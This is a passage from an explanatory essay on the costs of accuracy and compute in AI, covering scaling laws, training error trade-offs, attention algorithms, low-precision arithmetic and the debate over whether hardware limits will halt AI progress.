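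Keeping the earlier reasoning made an even bigger difference. At maximum effort, it raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost by a third, because the model could build on its earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6. These models were held back because they wasted much of their compute, not because they had too little of it.

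ARC Prize also runs competitions that strictly limit each entry's hardware and time. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's problem of finding the best program for a given machine. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in 2025 scored 24% on the second test, at 20 cents per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% a year later.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics chips and a limit of twelve hours. Several agents write and test programs that might turn one grid into the other, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. To fit a model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) onto this hardware, Frieder removed parts of it and stored much of the rest at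 three bits per number. The twelve hours don't include the computation used to train the model.

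## What accuracy costs in trained models

Training a model is a search for good values of its parameters, or weights, and developers always stop before the search is complete. They also use a network that can't represent the ideal predictor, train it on only a sample of the world's data, and round its numbers to save memory. All of these shortcuts reduce accuracy, and researchers have measured by how much.

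### Fitting even a tiny network is NP-hard

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) studied a network with n inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. They proved that it is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) to decide whether any weights and thresholds give the right output for every training example.

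The difficulty comes from the number of inputs. With two inputs, the examples are points on a plane, and each hidden node divides them with a straight line. For 1,000 points, there are only about 500,000 lines to consider, one through each pair of points, because shifting a line without crossing a point doesn't change which points fall on each side. With 100 inputs, each hidden node divides 100-dimensional space with a flat boundary. Fixing such a boundary takes 100 points, and there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose them.

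Developers nevertheless train networks with billions of weights using gradient descent. This method calculates how the loss, a measure of the network's error, would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Gradient descent is a heuristic, since it may stop far from the best weights.

The theorem is about fitting every example perfectly with a network that may be barely large enough, so gradient descent doesn't contradict it. A bigger network makes the task easy. With one hidden node per example, we can pick a direction along which no two examples coincide, order the examples along it, and put a threshold in each gap. The output node then switches its answer wherever the labels change.

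But a network can fit its training examples without learning anything that helps it with new ones. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave 50,000 photographs random labels and trained ordinary image-recognition networks on them. Gradient descent found weights that reproduced every label, but the networks did no better than chance on new photographs.

### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, analysed how much effort the search for weights deserves. They compared four values of the loss on new data:

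- L₁, the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve
- L₂, the lowest loss that the chosen network could achieve with any weights
- L₃, the loss of the weights that best fit the training examples
- L₄, the loss of the weights that the training method actually finds

The excess loss then splits into three parts:

L₄ − L₁ = (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂) + (L₄ − L₃)

The approximation error, L₂ − L₁, comes from the limits of the network, the estimation error, L₃ − L₂, from the finite number of examples, and the optimisation error, L₄ − L₃, from stopping the search early. If L₁ to L₄ are 1.00, 1.10, 1.15 and 1.17, a perfect search would reduce the loss by only 0.02, while a better network could reduce it by up to 0.10.

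When examples are scarce, it makes sense to keep searching until the optimisation error is negligible. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains that if compute is scarce instead, time for a more thorough search has to come from using fewer examples, which may raise the estimation error, or a simpler family of models, which may raise the approximation error.

### Why a cruder method can win

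Full-batch gradient descent goes through every training example before each weight update. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after every example, so each step takes little compute but is noisy.

Suppose a simple model has 100 weights and its loss has a single minimum. Full-batch gradient descent starts with an optimisation error of 1 and halves it at each step. Stochastic gradient descent has an optimisation error of 100/k after k steps. These rates are typical for such problems, but the constants are illustrative. With a million training examples, the two methods need the following numbers of gradient calculations, counting one per example used in each step.

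| Optimisation error | Full-batch | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 million | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 14 million | 1 million |
| 0.000001 | 20 million | 100 million |
| 0.000000001 | 30 million | 100 billion |

Full-batch descent is far better at finding very precise answers, but that precision is of little use here. If the estimation error is 100/n for n examples, it is 0.0001 for a million examples, however precise the optimisation is. Stochastic descent reduces the optimisation error to the same level in one pass through the data, with a fourteenth of the work that full-batch descent needs.

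Now suppose that examples are unlimited but there is only enough compute for a million gradient calculations. Stochastic descent can use a million different examples once each, for a total error of

100/1,000,000 + 100/1,000,000 = 0.0002

Full-batch descent has to divide the budget. If it takes s steps, it can use only 1,000,000/s examples, and its total error is

100 × s/1,000,000 + 1/2^s

The error of full-batch descent is lowest at 13 steps on about 77,000 examples, where it is 0.0014, seven times that of stochastic descent. Full-batch descent would need nearly nine times the compute to match stochastic descent. With a budget of a billion calculations, its error would be about 12 times that of stochastic descent. Stochastic descent is the cruder method, but it does better because it uses the budget on new examples instead of on fitting old ones precisely.

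The loss of a neural network has many local minima, so this calculation is only a guide to training one. Developers also use batches of examples, since chips can process many at once. Averaging over 100 examples reduces the noise in a step only tenfold, but on parallel hardware the step may take hardly any longer than a step using one example.

Some methods fall between the two extremes. *Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015) studies one that occasionally calculates the full gradient and uses it to cancel most of the noise in the steps that use only a few examples. The same trade-off applies to such methods, because time spent revisiting an example can't be spent on a new one.

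### The scaling-law formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data and training compute. For language models, the error, called the loss, is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gave that token a probability of about 14%.

The most widely used formula comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the loss is

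L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies the N term as approximation error and the D term as estimation error, which matches Bottou and Bousquet's split. Optimisation error has no term of its own, because the formula describes well-tuned training, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out.

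Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating the gradient takes about four more operations per parameter.

With compute fixed, a developer can afford a larger model only by training it on fewer tokens. Increasing N by 1% and reducing D by 1% lowers the first reducible term by about α% and raises the second by about β%. At the best split, these changes cancel:

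α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), where C is the compute, and the best D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). The reducible loss then falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). *Predict before you train* (2026) gives the 2022 exponents as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154).

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. The table shows the results of their formula, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, for both models and for the best split of Chinchilla's compute.

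| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 32 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 3.0 trillion |
| Loss due to model size | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.132 |
| Total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 | 1.93 |

Too little data added five times as much to Gopher's loss as too few parameters did, and Chinchilla outperformed it, as expected. Near the best split between data and parameters, though, changing the split barely affects the loss. According to the formula, Chinchilla had more than twice the ideal number of parameters, but this raised its loss by less than 0.01.

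### What it costs to halve the error

If the reducible loss falls as C^(−f), halving it requires 2^(1/f) times the compute.

| Cut in reducible loss | f = 0.05 | f = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 times the compute | 2 times |
| 50% | 1 million times | 100 times |
| 75% | 1 trillion times | 10,000 times |

If a training run costs $10 million, halving its reducible loss would cost about $1 billion with the larger exponent and $10 trillion with the smaller one. A large company could afford the first, but the second is about a third of the United States' yearly output.

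The exponent of 0.05 comes from a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and notes that those of about 0.05 describe the total loss, while larger ones, such as Chinchilla's, describe only the reducible part. Both can be right about the same models, because if a third of the loss is reducible, a 15% cut in that third lowers the total by 5%. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes closer to 100 times as much compute than to a million times, and no amount of compute can halve the total loss if more than half of it is irreducible.

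The 2020 study also gave different advice on how to divide extra compute between model size and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the study recommended increasing model size as C^0.73 and data as only C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. This helps to explain why models of that period, such as GPT-3, were so large relative to the amount of data used to train them.

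### How far to trust the formulas

In 2024 Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced much of the disagreement between the two studies to how they counted parameters. The 2020 study left out those in the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers and makes up a large share of a small model. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which studied networks whose units communicate in pulses, found an exponent of about 0.75 for model size when it left out the same parameters, close to the 2020 study's 0.73.

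The 2022 fit had problems too. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed its data in 2024 and obtained exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. With these exponents, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.18), so halving it takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90 times. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reanalysed the Chinchilla data and several other datasets, and found that nearly all the fits depended on the range of models included.

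Predictions just beyond the measured range can be very accurate. The spiking-model study fitted its formula to small models, then trained one with ten times as much compute as the largest of them. The predicted loss was 2.74 and the measured loss was 2.76. Predicting the effect of a millionfold increase in compute is much riskier. Any fitted law also describes only one way of training, and a better method can lower the loss at every level of compute.

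The 2022 formula also assumes that fresh text is always available. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds training length as a separate variable and a term for overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training examples. This term grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of data. The new formula predicted better than its rivals in 16 of 18 tests that used more compute or data than the fitting had. Under this formula, when data is expensive, it is better to train smaller models with more passes over less data. A developer short of data therefore needs to fit the data more carefully, as Bottou and Bousquet's analysis would suggest.

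### From a lower loss to better answers

A small fall in loss can produce a large gain on a task, because the loss averages over all tokens and a task may depend on very few. Suppose a type of question depends on one token in every thousand, and training raises the model's probability for that token from 1% to 90%. The model goes from nearly always failing such questions to nearly always answering them correctly, but its average loss falls by only ln(90)/1,000, or 0.0045, which is about 0.2% of Chinchilla's total loss.

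Small improvements compound over a long answer, as they do over a plan with many steps. If every token of a 200-token answer has to be right, cutting the average loss per token from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the chance of success from 13.5% to 82%.

Some apparently sudden gains come from all-or-nothing scoring. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that several abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew had improved smoothly when scored with partial credit. A user who needs a completely correct answer may still care about the jump.

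Other falls in loss don't improve a model's answers. The model may have become better at predicting web-page formatting or sports results, which doesn't help it with algebra, or it may already answer nearly every question in a test correctly. Better prediction can even make answers worse. In 2021 Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked models questions that many people get wrong because of popular myths, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. They were better at predicting what people write, including the myths.

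Diminishing returns in loss don't imply diminishing returns in usefulness, and a particular ability may not improve even if loss falls steadily. Predicting performance on a task therefore requires measuring performance on that task as well as loss.

### Exact attention with less data movement

To relate tokens to one another, attention uses three lists of numbers for each token i, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The output for token i is an average of the values, with the most weight on tokens whose keys match its query:

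output = (sum over j of e^(qᵢ·kⱼ) × vⱼ) / (sum over j of e^(qᵢ·kⱼ))

Here qᵢ·kⱼ means multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The model does this for every pair of query and key, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work.

Attention takes little of a model's arithmetic when the text is short. In a standard design, it takes as much arithmetic per token as the rest of the model when the text's length in tokens is about six times the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. For a width of 8,192, that is about 49,000 tokens, and at a million tokens attention takes 20 times as much arithmetic as everything else.

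From about 2019, researchers proposed many approximations of attention that need less computation. Sparse attention compares each query with only some of the keys. Linear attention replaces e^(q·k) with a product f(q)·f(k), where f turns a query or key into a new list of numbers. The model can then combine all the keys and values into one running summary and apply each query to it, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Performer, introduced in 2020, uses random numbers to construct f so that the product is provably close to the exponential.

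Most of these methods failed to replace exact attention. Many were hardly faster on real chips at the lengths people used, and some gave worse results. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues introduced a better way to save time, FlashAttention, which calculates exact attention but moves less data.

An AI chip has a small, fast memory next to its processors and a much larger, slower one further away. Standard programs wrote the whole table of query–key scores to the slow memory and read it back. FlashAttention processes the keys in blocks that fit in the fast memory, and keeps only the highest score so far and running totals for the top and bottom of the fraction.

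Suppose the first key has a score of 1 and a value of 10. Its weight relative to the highest score so far is 1, so the weighted sum of values is 10 and the sum of weights is 1. If the next key has a score of 3 and a value of 20, the program multiplies both sums by e^(1−3), or 0.135, and adds the new key's contribution, which makes them 21.35 and 1.135. Their ratio is 18.8, exactly what the full formula gives, and the program doesn't need to store every score to compute it.

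In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2 model, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard program because it recalculated some scores instead of storing them. But it moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3 and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. The number of operations was a poor measure of running time, and an exact method that used the hardware well outperformed approximations that needed far fewer operations.

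### The return of approximate attention

FlashAttention's computation still grows with the square of the text's length, so it doesn't solve the problem for very long texts. As developers began selling models that process whole books and codebases, they returned to approximations, usually combined with exact attention.

DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, uses a small program that needs little computation to score all the earlier tokens, then applies full attention only to the 2,048 with the highest scores, or about one in 62 when there are 128,000 tokens. The number of scoring steps still grows with the square of the text's length, but each step takes much less computation than in full attention. V3.2-Exp scored 79.9% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 80.7% for a similar model that used full attention, and 89.3% on a mathematics competition, compared with 88.4%, so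 the approximation caused little measurable loss of accuracy on these tests.

Linear attention loses more accuracy because its summary has a fixed size, typically 128 × 128, or 16,384, numbers. Exact attention stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every token, so it stores more than the summary does after 64 tokens. A model with a fixed summary has to discard details of a long text before it receives a question that may depend on them.

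MiniMax found that the loss of accuracy can matter. Its January 2025 model used linear attention in seven of every eight layers. For its M2 model later that year, the company went back to full attention in every layer, after finding that the mixed design did worse on multi-step reasoning problems at larger scale. But around the same time Moonshot, another Chinese company, reported good results with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer.

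Researchers are still looking for a complete replacement. The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* reports that outside tests support much of what the Miami company Subquadratic says about its faster model, though doubts remain. Theorists are also studying the limits of designs that need less computation. *Limitations and Comparisons of Attention Mechanisms* (Ye, 2026) presents lower bounds for linear, sparse and mixed attention.

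### What remains of the proofs about attention

The strongest theoretical reason to expect exact attention to stay slow to compute came from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI refuted in October 2026. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, by Alman and Song, considers n tokens whose queries and keys each contain about log n numbers. If those numbers all stay well below √(log n) in size, a program can calculate attention very accurately in almost linear time. If they can reach a constant multiple of √(log n), the hypothesis implies that no method can do this in n^(2−q) steps for any fixed q above zero.

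The reason is that attention with large scores can search through all pairs. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives a simple version of this argument. Suppose the queries and keys are lists of whole numbers, and we want to find each query's highest score with any key. We use the keys as values too, and multiply the queries by a large constant so that nearly all the weight goes to the best keys. The dot product of each output with its original query is then an average score very close to the highest. With a million keys and a constant of 160, the error is at most 0.09, so rounding to the nearest whole number gives the exact answer. A fast method for attention would therefore give a fast method for this search.

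Refuting the hypothesis did not overturn these lower bounds. Huang and Chen point out that the proofs use an intermediate problem called orthogonal vectors, and remain valid if that problem is hard. In an everyday version, two companies have n employees each, and a list shows the hours when each person is busy. The task is to determine whether some pair, one from each company, has no busy hour in common. According to the orthogonal vectors conjecture, checking all n² pairs is essentially the best possible method, even when the number of hours is only a constant multiple of log n.

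This conjecture followed from the old hypothesis but doesn't imply it. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, describes the conjecture as still open in November 2026 and says that the new satisfiability methods aren't known to give a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors. Chukhin also proved, without any conjecture, that circuits with a fixed number of layers can't do much better than checking every pair, at least when the lists of hours are somewhat longer. The proof doesn't cover programs in general.

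The lower bounds on attention are therefore less secure than they were, but nobody has refuted them. The near-quadratic and near-cubic conjectures that were refuted in the same month make it reasonable to doubt these bounds too. But an improvement as tiny as the ones that refuted those conjectures would hardly reduce the computation attention requires.

Theorists have also found faster methods for special cases. In *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, Gupta, Huang and colleagues gave one that works for scores of any size when each query and key has a fixed number of entries, d. Huang and Chen reduced the running time to nearly linear for d = 2 or 3 and about n^(4/3) for d = 4 or 5. But for d = 128, a common size in language models, their exponent is 1.97. At a million tokens, that would save only about a third of the running time even with no extra constant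 factors, and those are likely to be enormous.

Lower bounds can also apply to faster alternatives to transformers. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2025) proved that a transformer can find the most similar pair in a collection of documents. Assuming a conjecture of this kind, they also proved that no method that takes substantially fewer than n² steps can always do so. A design that takes substantially fewer steps must therefore fail on some inputs that a transformer can handle. DeepSeek's results suggest that such failures can be rare in ordinary use, though MiniMax's suggest that they aren't always.

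### Fewer bits per number

Alman and Song suggest that their boundary helps explain why low-precision arithmetic works well in practice, since it is also effective when numbers are small. But low precision saves time mainly because numbers with fewer bits are faster to move and multiply. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number and 35 gigabytes at four bits.

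Four bits can represent only 16 values. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, a program can round each to the nearest tenth, with an error of at most 0.05. These errors partly cancel when a model adds up thousands of products. But a single unusually large weight can make rounding much less accurate for the whole group. If the 16 values have to cover the range from −8 to 7, they are a whole unit apart, and every weight between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero.

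In 2022 Elias Frantar and colleagues published GPTQ, a method that rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the rounding errors. They tested it on OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, by measuring perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), where lower is better.

| Bits per weight | Simple rounding | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 8.34 | 8.34 |
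| 4 | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| 3 | about 7,300 | 8.68 |

At four bits per weight, GPTQ cut the model to a quarter of its size and raised its loss by less than 0.004. At three bits, GPTQ raised the loss by 0.04, while simple rounding made the model unusable, so the approximation method mattered much more here than the number of bits.

Models that use their parameters more fully may be harder to compress. In 2024 Tanishq Kumar and colleagues found that rounding their parameters harmed models more when they had been trained on more data, and that beyond some point extra training made the rounded model worse.

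Training in low precision is harder than rounding a finished model, because rounding can erase small changes to the weights. In a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged, even after a thousand additions. Developers therefore keep a more precise copy of the weights for the updates and use lower-precision numbers for most of the multiplication.

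With such precautions, DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in eight-bit arithmetic. In trials on two smaller models, the loss with eight-bit training stayed within 0.25% of that with 16-bit training. In 2025 researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters in four-bit arithmetic on 10 trillion tokens. It scored 62.58% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for an eight-bit version.

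The scaling laws give a rough idea of whether this loss of accuracy is worth accepting. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about twice as many eight-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. With an exponent of 0.15, doubling the compute lowers the reducible loss by 10%, or about 0.025 for a model like Chinchilla. An increase of 0.25% in the total loss would be about 0.005. So if eight-bit training ran twice as fast in practice, the extra compute would lower the loss by about five times as much as the reduced precision raised it. Developers can't keep shortening numbers for long, because after they go from 16 bits to four, two more halvings bring them to a single bit.

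## Whether limits on hardware will stop progress

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, known for methods that let large models run in four-bit arithmetic, considers shorter numbers one of several hardware improvements that are nearly used up. In his December 2025 essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen", he argues that hardware can't keep supplying the growth in compute that AI progress has depended on.

### Dettmers's case

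The essay starts from the fact that computation is physical. A processor has to bring two numbers to the same place before it can combine them, which takes time and energy. A chip keeps data close to its processors in stores called caches. The largest cache uses the same technology as the smallest, but it is slower because its data have further to travel. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but data movement only a little more efficient, so memory now fills almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers writes that engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough. He thinks the transformer is already close to the best possible design for hardware with these limits.

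He then argues that linear progress needs exponential resources in every field. Resources take up space and interfere with one another, and most new ideas in a mature field refine old ones, so their benefits overlap. In physics, individuals once made great advances, but experiments that now cost billions of dollars have not explained dark matter.

For years, improvements in graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) hid this problem. Each dollar bought exponentially more computation, so developers could get steady gains without exponentially rising costs. Dettmers says GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have made one-time improvements, such as specialized circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, faster memory, and eight-bit and then four-bit arithmetic. He expected improvements in how companies connect chips within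 a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, each gain would cost several times as much as the last, so he thought scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

Dettmers argues that even superintelligence would not overcome these limits, because it too would need exponential resources and would have little left to improve in chips or the transformer. He thinks it could fill gaps in what AI can do but not extend the frontier. He also holds that "AGI" should include physical work, for which training data are very expensive to collect.

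He takes AI seriously as a tool. A month later he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text.

Dettmers is largely right about moving data. Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from memory outside the chip took more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. But Dettmers overstates one detail, that the cost of movement grows with the square of the distance. The delay in a bare wire does grow that way, but designers insert amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay roughly proportional to length.

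### Have GPUs stopped improving?

The table uses Nvidia's specifications for four generations of data-centre chips.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Power | Operations per joule | Data from memory per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 trillion | 300 W | 0.42 trillion | 0.9 terabytes |
| A100 (2020) | 312 trillion | 400 W | 0.78 trillion | 1.6 terabytes |
| H100 (2022) | 989 trillion | 700 W | 1.41 trillion | 3.4 terabytes |
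| B200 (2024) | 2,250 trillion | 1,000 W | 2.25 trillion | 8 terabytes |

Operations per joule rose more than fivefold in seven years. Performance per dollar rose about as much, if a V100 cost roughly $10,000 and a B200 costs roughly $35,000 (prices vary a lot between buyers). The V100 already had 16-bit arithmetic, special multiplying circuits and fast stacked memory, and the table counts only 16-bit operations, so neither those features nor shorter numbers can explain the later gains. GPU performance per dollar therefore did not peak around 2018.

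But a fivefold gain in seven years is only about 26% a year. According to Epoch AI, the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If each dollar buys 26% more computation every year, spending has to grow about 2.6-fold a year to account for the rest. Dettmers is therefore right that most of the growth in AI companies' compute now comes from higher spending, and only a small part from better chips.

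Memory fell behind arithmetic between the V100 and the H100, then caught up slightly with the B200. For each byte it could fetch from memory, the V100 could do 139 operations, the H100 295 and the B200 281. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a newer measure of inference capacity that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for eight-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

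SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that the amount of data a GPU can fetch per second grows two- or threefold each generation, while the time it waits for each request has not improved at all. One setup on the B200 should be able to write up to 3,047 tokens a second for one user if speed depended only on how much data it can fetch per second, but real systems are far slower. Much of the lost time is spent starting and coordinating many small programs on the chip, and better software can reduce it.

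### Unused capacity

Dan Fu, a researcher at the AI computing company Together AI who had worked on FlashAttention, replied within days in "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises the reply. Fu argued that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that inference often uses less than 10%. He also argued that models lag behind hardware. The models people were using in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had not yet produced any models. The two men debated the question the next month on the podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*.

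DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, one of Fu's examples, to check Fu's figure for how much of a chip's maximum speed is used in training. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It used 2.66 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is 17% of the chip's eight-bit maximum, in line with Fu's figure, but 35% of its 16-bit maximum. Some of the apparent waste comes from using the eight-bit maximum as the benchmark, since chips can reach it only when all the work is in eight-bit arithmetic.

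The figure for inference is low largely because of the problem Dettmers describes. To write one token for one user, a chip has to fetch every parameter the model uses, and it does only two operations with each. At eight bits per parameter, a B200 could do about 560 operations in the time it takes to fetch one parameter, so serving a single user uses less than half a percent of its arithmetic capacity. The chip would have to serve about 280 users at once to use all of that capacity, but in practice the stored keys and values for long texts fill the memory first. Software can recover only some of the unused capacity.

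Better use of existing chips is also a one-time gain. Raising utilization from 20% to 100%, which nobody expects, would multiply useful computation by five. Compute at leading companies has been growing about fourfold a year, so this would equal about 14 months of growth.

Fu's other point, that models lag behind hardware, turned out to be the more important one.

Dettmers's own earlier work also suggests that ideas can matter more than chips. In 2024 he experimented with a small open model that could fix almost none of the software bugs in a standard test, partly because it miscopied function names. A program that matched each misspelt name to the nearest real one raised the score to 7%. Similar fixes brought it to 24%, close to the 25% that the much larger GPT-4o achieved at the time.

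### The distance to physical limits

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat,

k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

so one joule can pay for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers to get one eight-bit result discards at least eight bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) allows ten erasures per operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10¹³ at low precision, so there is room for a three-millionfold improvement.

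Ten erasures per operation is an optimistic assumption, because an ordinary eight-bit multiplier has a few hundred logic gates and nearly every gate discards information. With 300 erasures per operation, the limit would be about 10¹⁸ operations per joule, still 100,000 times what chips achieve now. Reversible computers, which avoid discarding information, could in principle pass Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a useful one.

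Engineers would need a different kind of chip long before reaching that limit. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current kind could become about 200 times as efficient. At the pace of the last four Nvidia generations, that improvement would take about 22 years. Physical limits are therefore not a reason to expect hardware gains to end in 2027, though manufacturing difficulties might slow them.

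Forethought also estimated how far software and chip production could go, leaving aside regulation and other human constraints.

| Source of growth | Room for growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 10¹² times | comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | 200 times, or about 3 million at Landauer's limit | energy per operation |
| Chip production | about 300,000 times on Earth | available solar energy |
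| Chip production in space | a further billion times | all the energy the Sun emits |

The software estimate is the weakest. Forethought estimates that a person's brain uses about 10²⁴ operations to learn over a lifetime, and guessed in early 2025 that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If the two kinds of operation are comparable, people learn 100,000 times more efficiently. Forethought then multiplied this by a factor from the middle of a range between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible brain. The comparison leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before learning began, and it relies on a guess about a model that did not yet exist. Forethought calls the work a rough research note. Even if the estimate is a million times too high, it leaves far more room for improvement than Dettmers allows.

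### Communication in very large training runs

Adding chips doesn't always speed up training, because each update of the weights depends on the one before. Within each update, the calculation must pass through every layer of the network and back, and chips must exchange results along the way.

Suppose a network has 120 layers and needs two exchanges per layer in each direction, 480 in all. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, an update takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, however many chips are working on it. (Light travels three kilometres in 10 microseconds, so most of this delay comes from equipment and software rather than distance.) A 90-day run could then make about 1.6 billion updates. If each update uses four million tokens, the run can process 6.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens. With one parameter for every 20 tokens, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, the run would take about 1.3 × 10³¹ operations.

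In 2024 Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph reached a similar figure with a much more detailed model. They found that a three-month run above about 10³¹ operations would be infeasible with current technology, and that above about 10²⁸ operations, chips would start to spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI put the largest run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. If the largest runs grew fourfold each year, they would reach 10²⁸ in a little over two years and 10³¹ in about seven.

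The lower threshold is close to Dettmers's forecast, but crossing it only makes training less efficient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph noted that developers could go much further by using more tokens per update or networks with fewer, wider layers. Reinforcement learning also needs less communication, because a model can make thousands of attempts at a problem on separate machines before anyone combines the results.

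### How long supply can keep growing

Compute was still growing fast in 2026. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter. Together they can do as much computation as two million H100s, double the previous quarter's total. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than companies' capacity to produce them.

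Electricity is likely to become a limit before physics does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. Forethought calculated that AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. If that consumption tripled every year, it would grow 100-fold in a little over four years, to between 10% and 30% of today's supply. Companies would then have to build power stations as fast as they add chips, and nobody has ever built them at that rate.

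Money limits growth on a similar timescale. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and is now close to $40 billion a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $640 billion, and a third to $2.6 trillion, about 8% of the United States' yearly output. So present growth rates probably have to fall before 2030. This is the strongest form of Dettmers's argument, but it implies that growth would slow a few years later than he predicted and that compute would still increase.

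Memory chips are already scarce. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market researcher IDC found supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the available capacity, which has raised the prices of phones and computers. New factories can relieve a shortage like this, but they take years to build.

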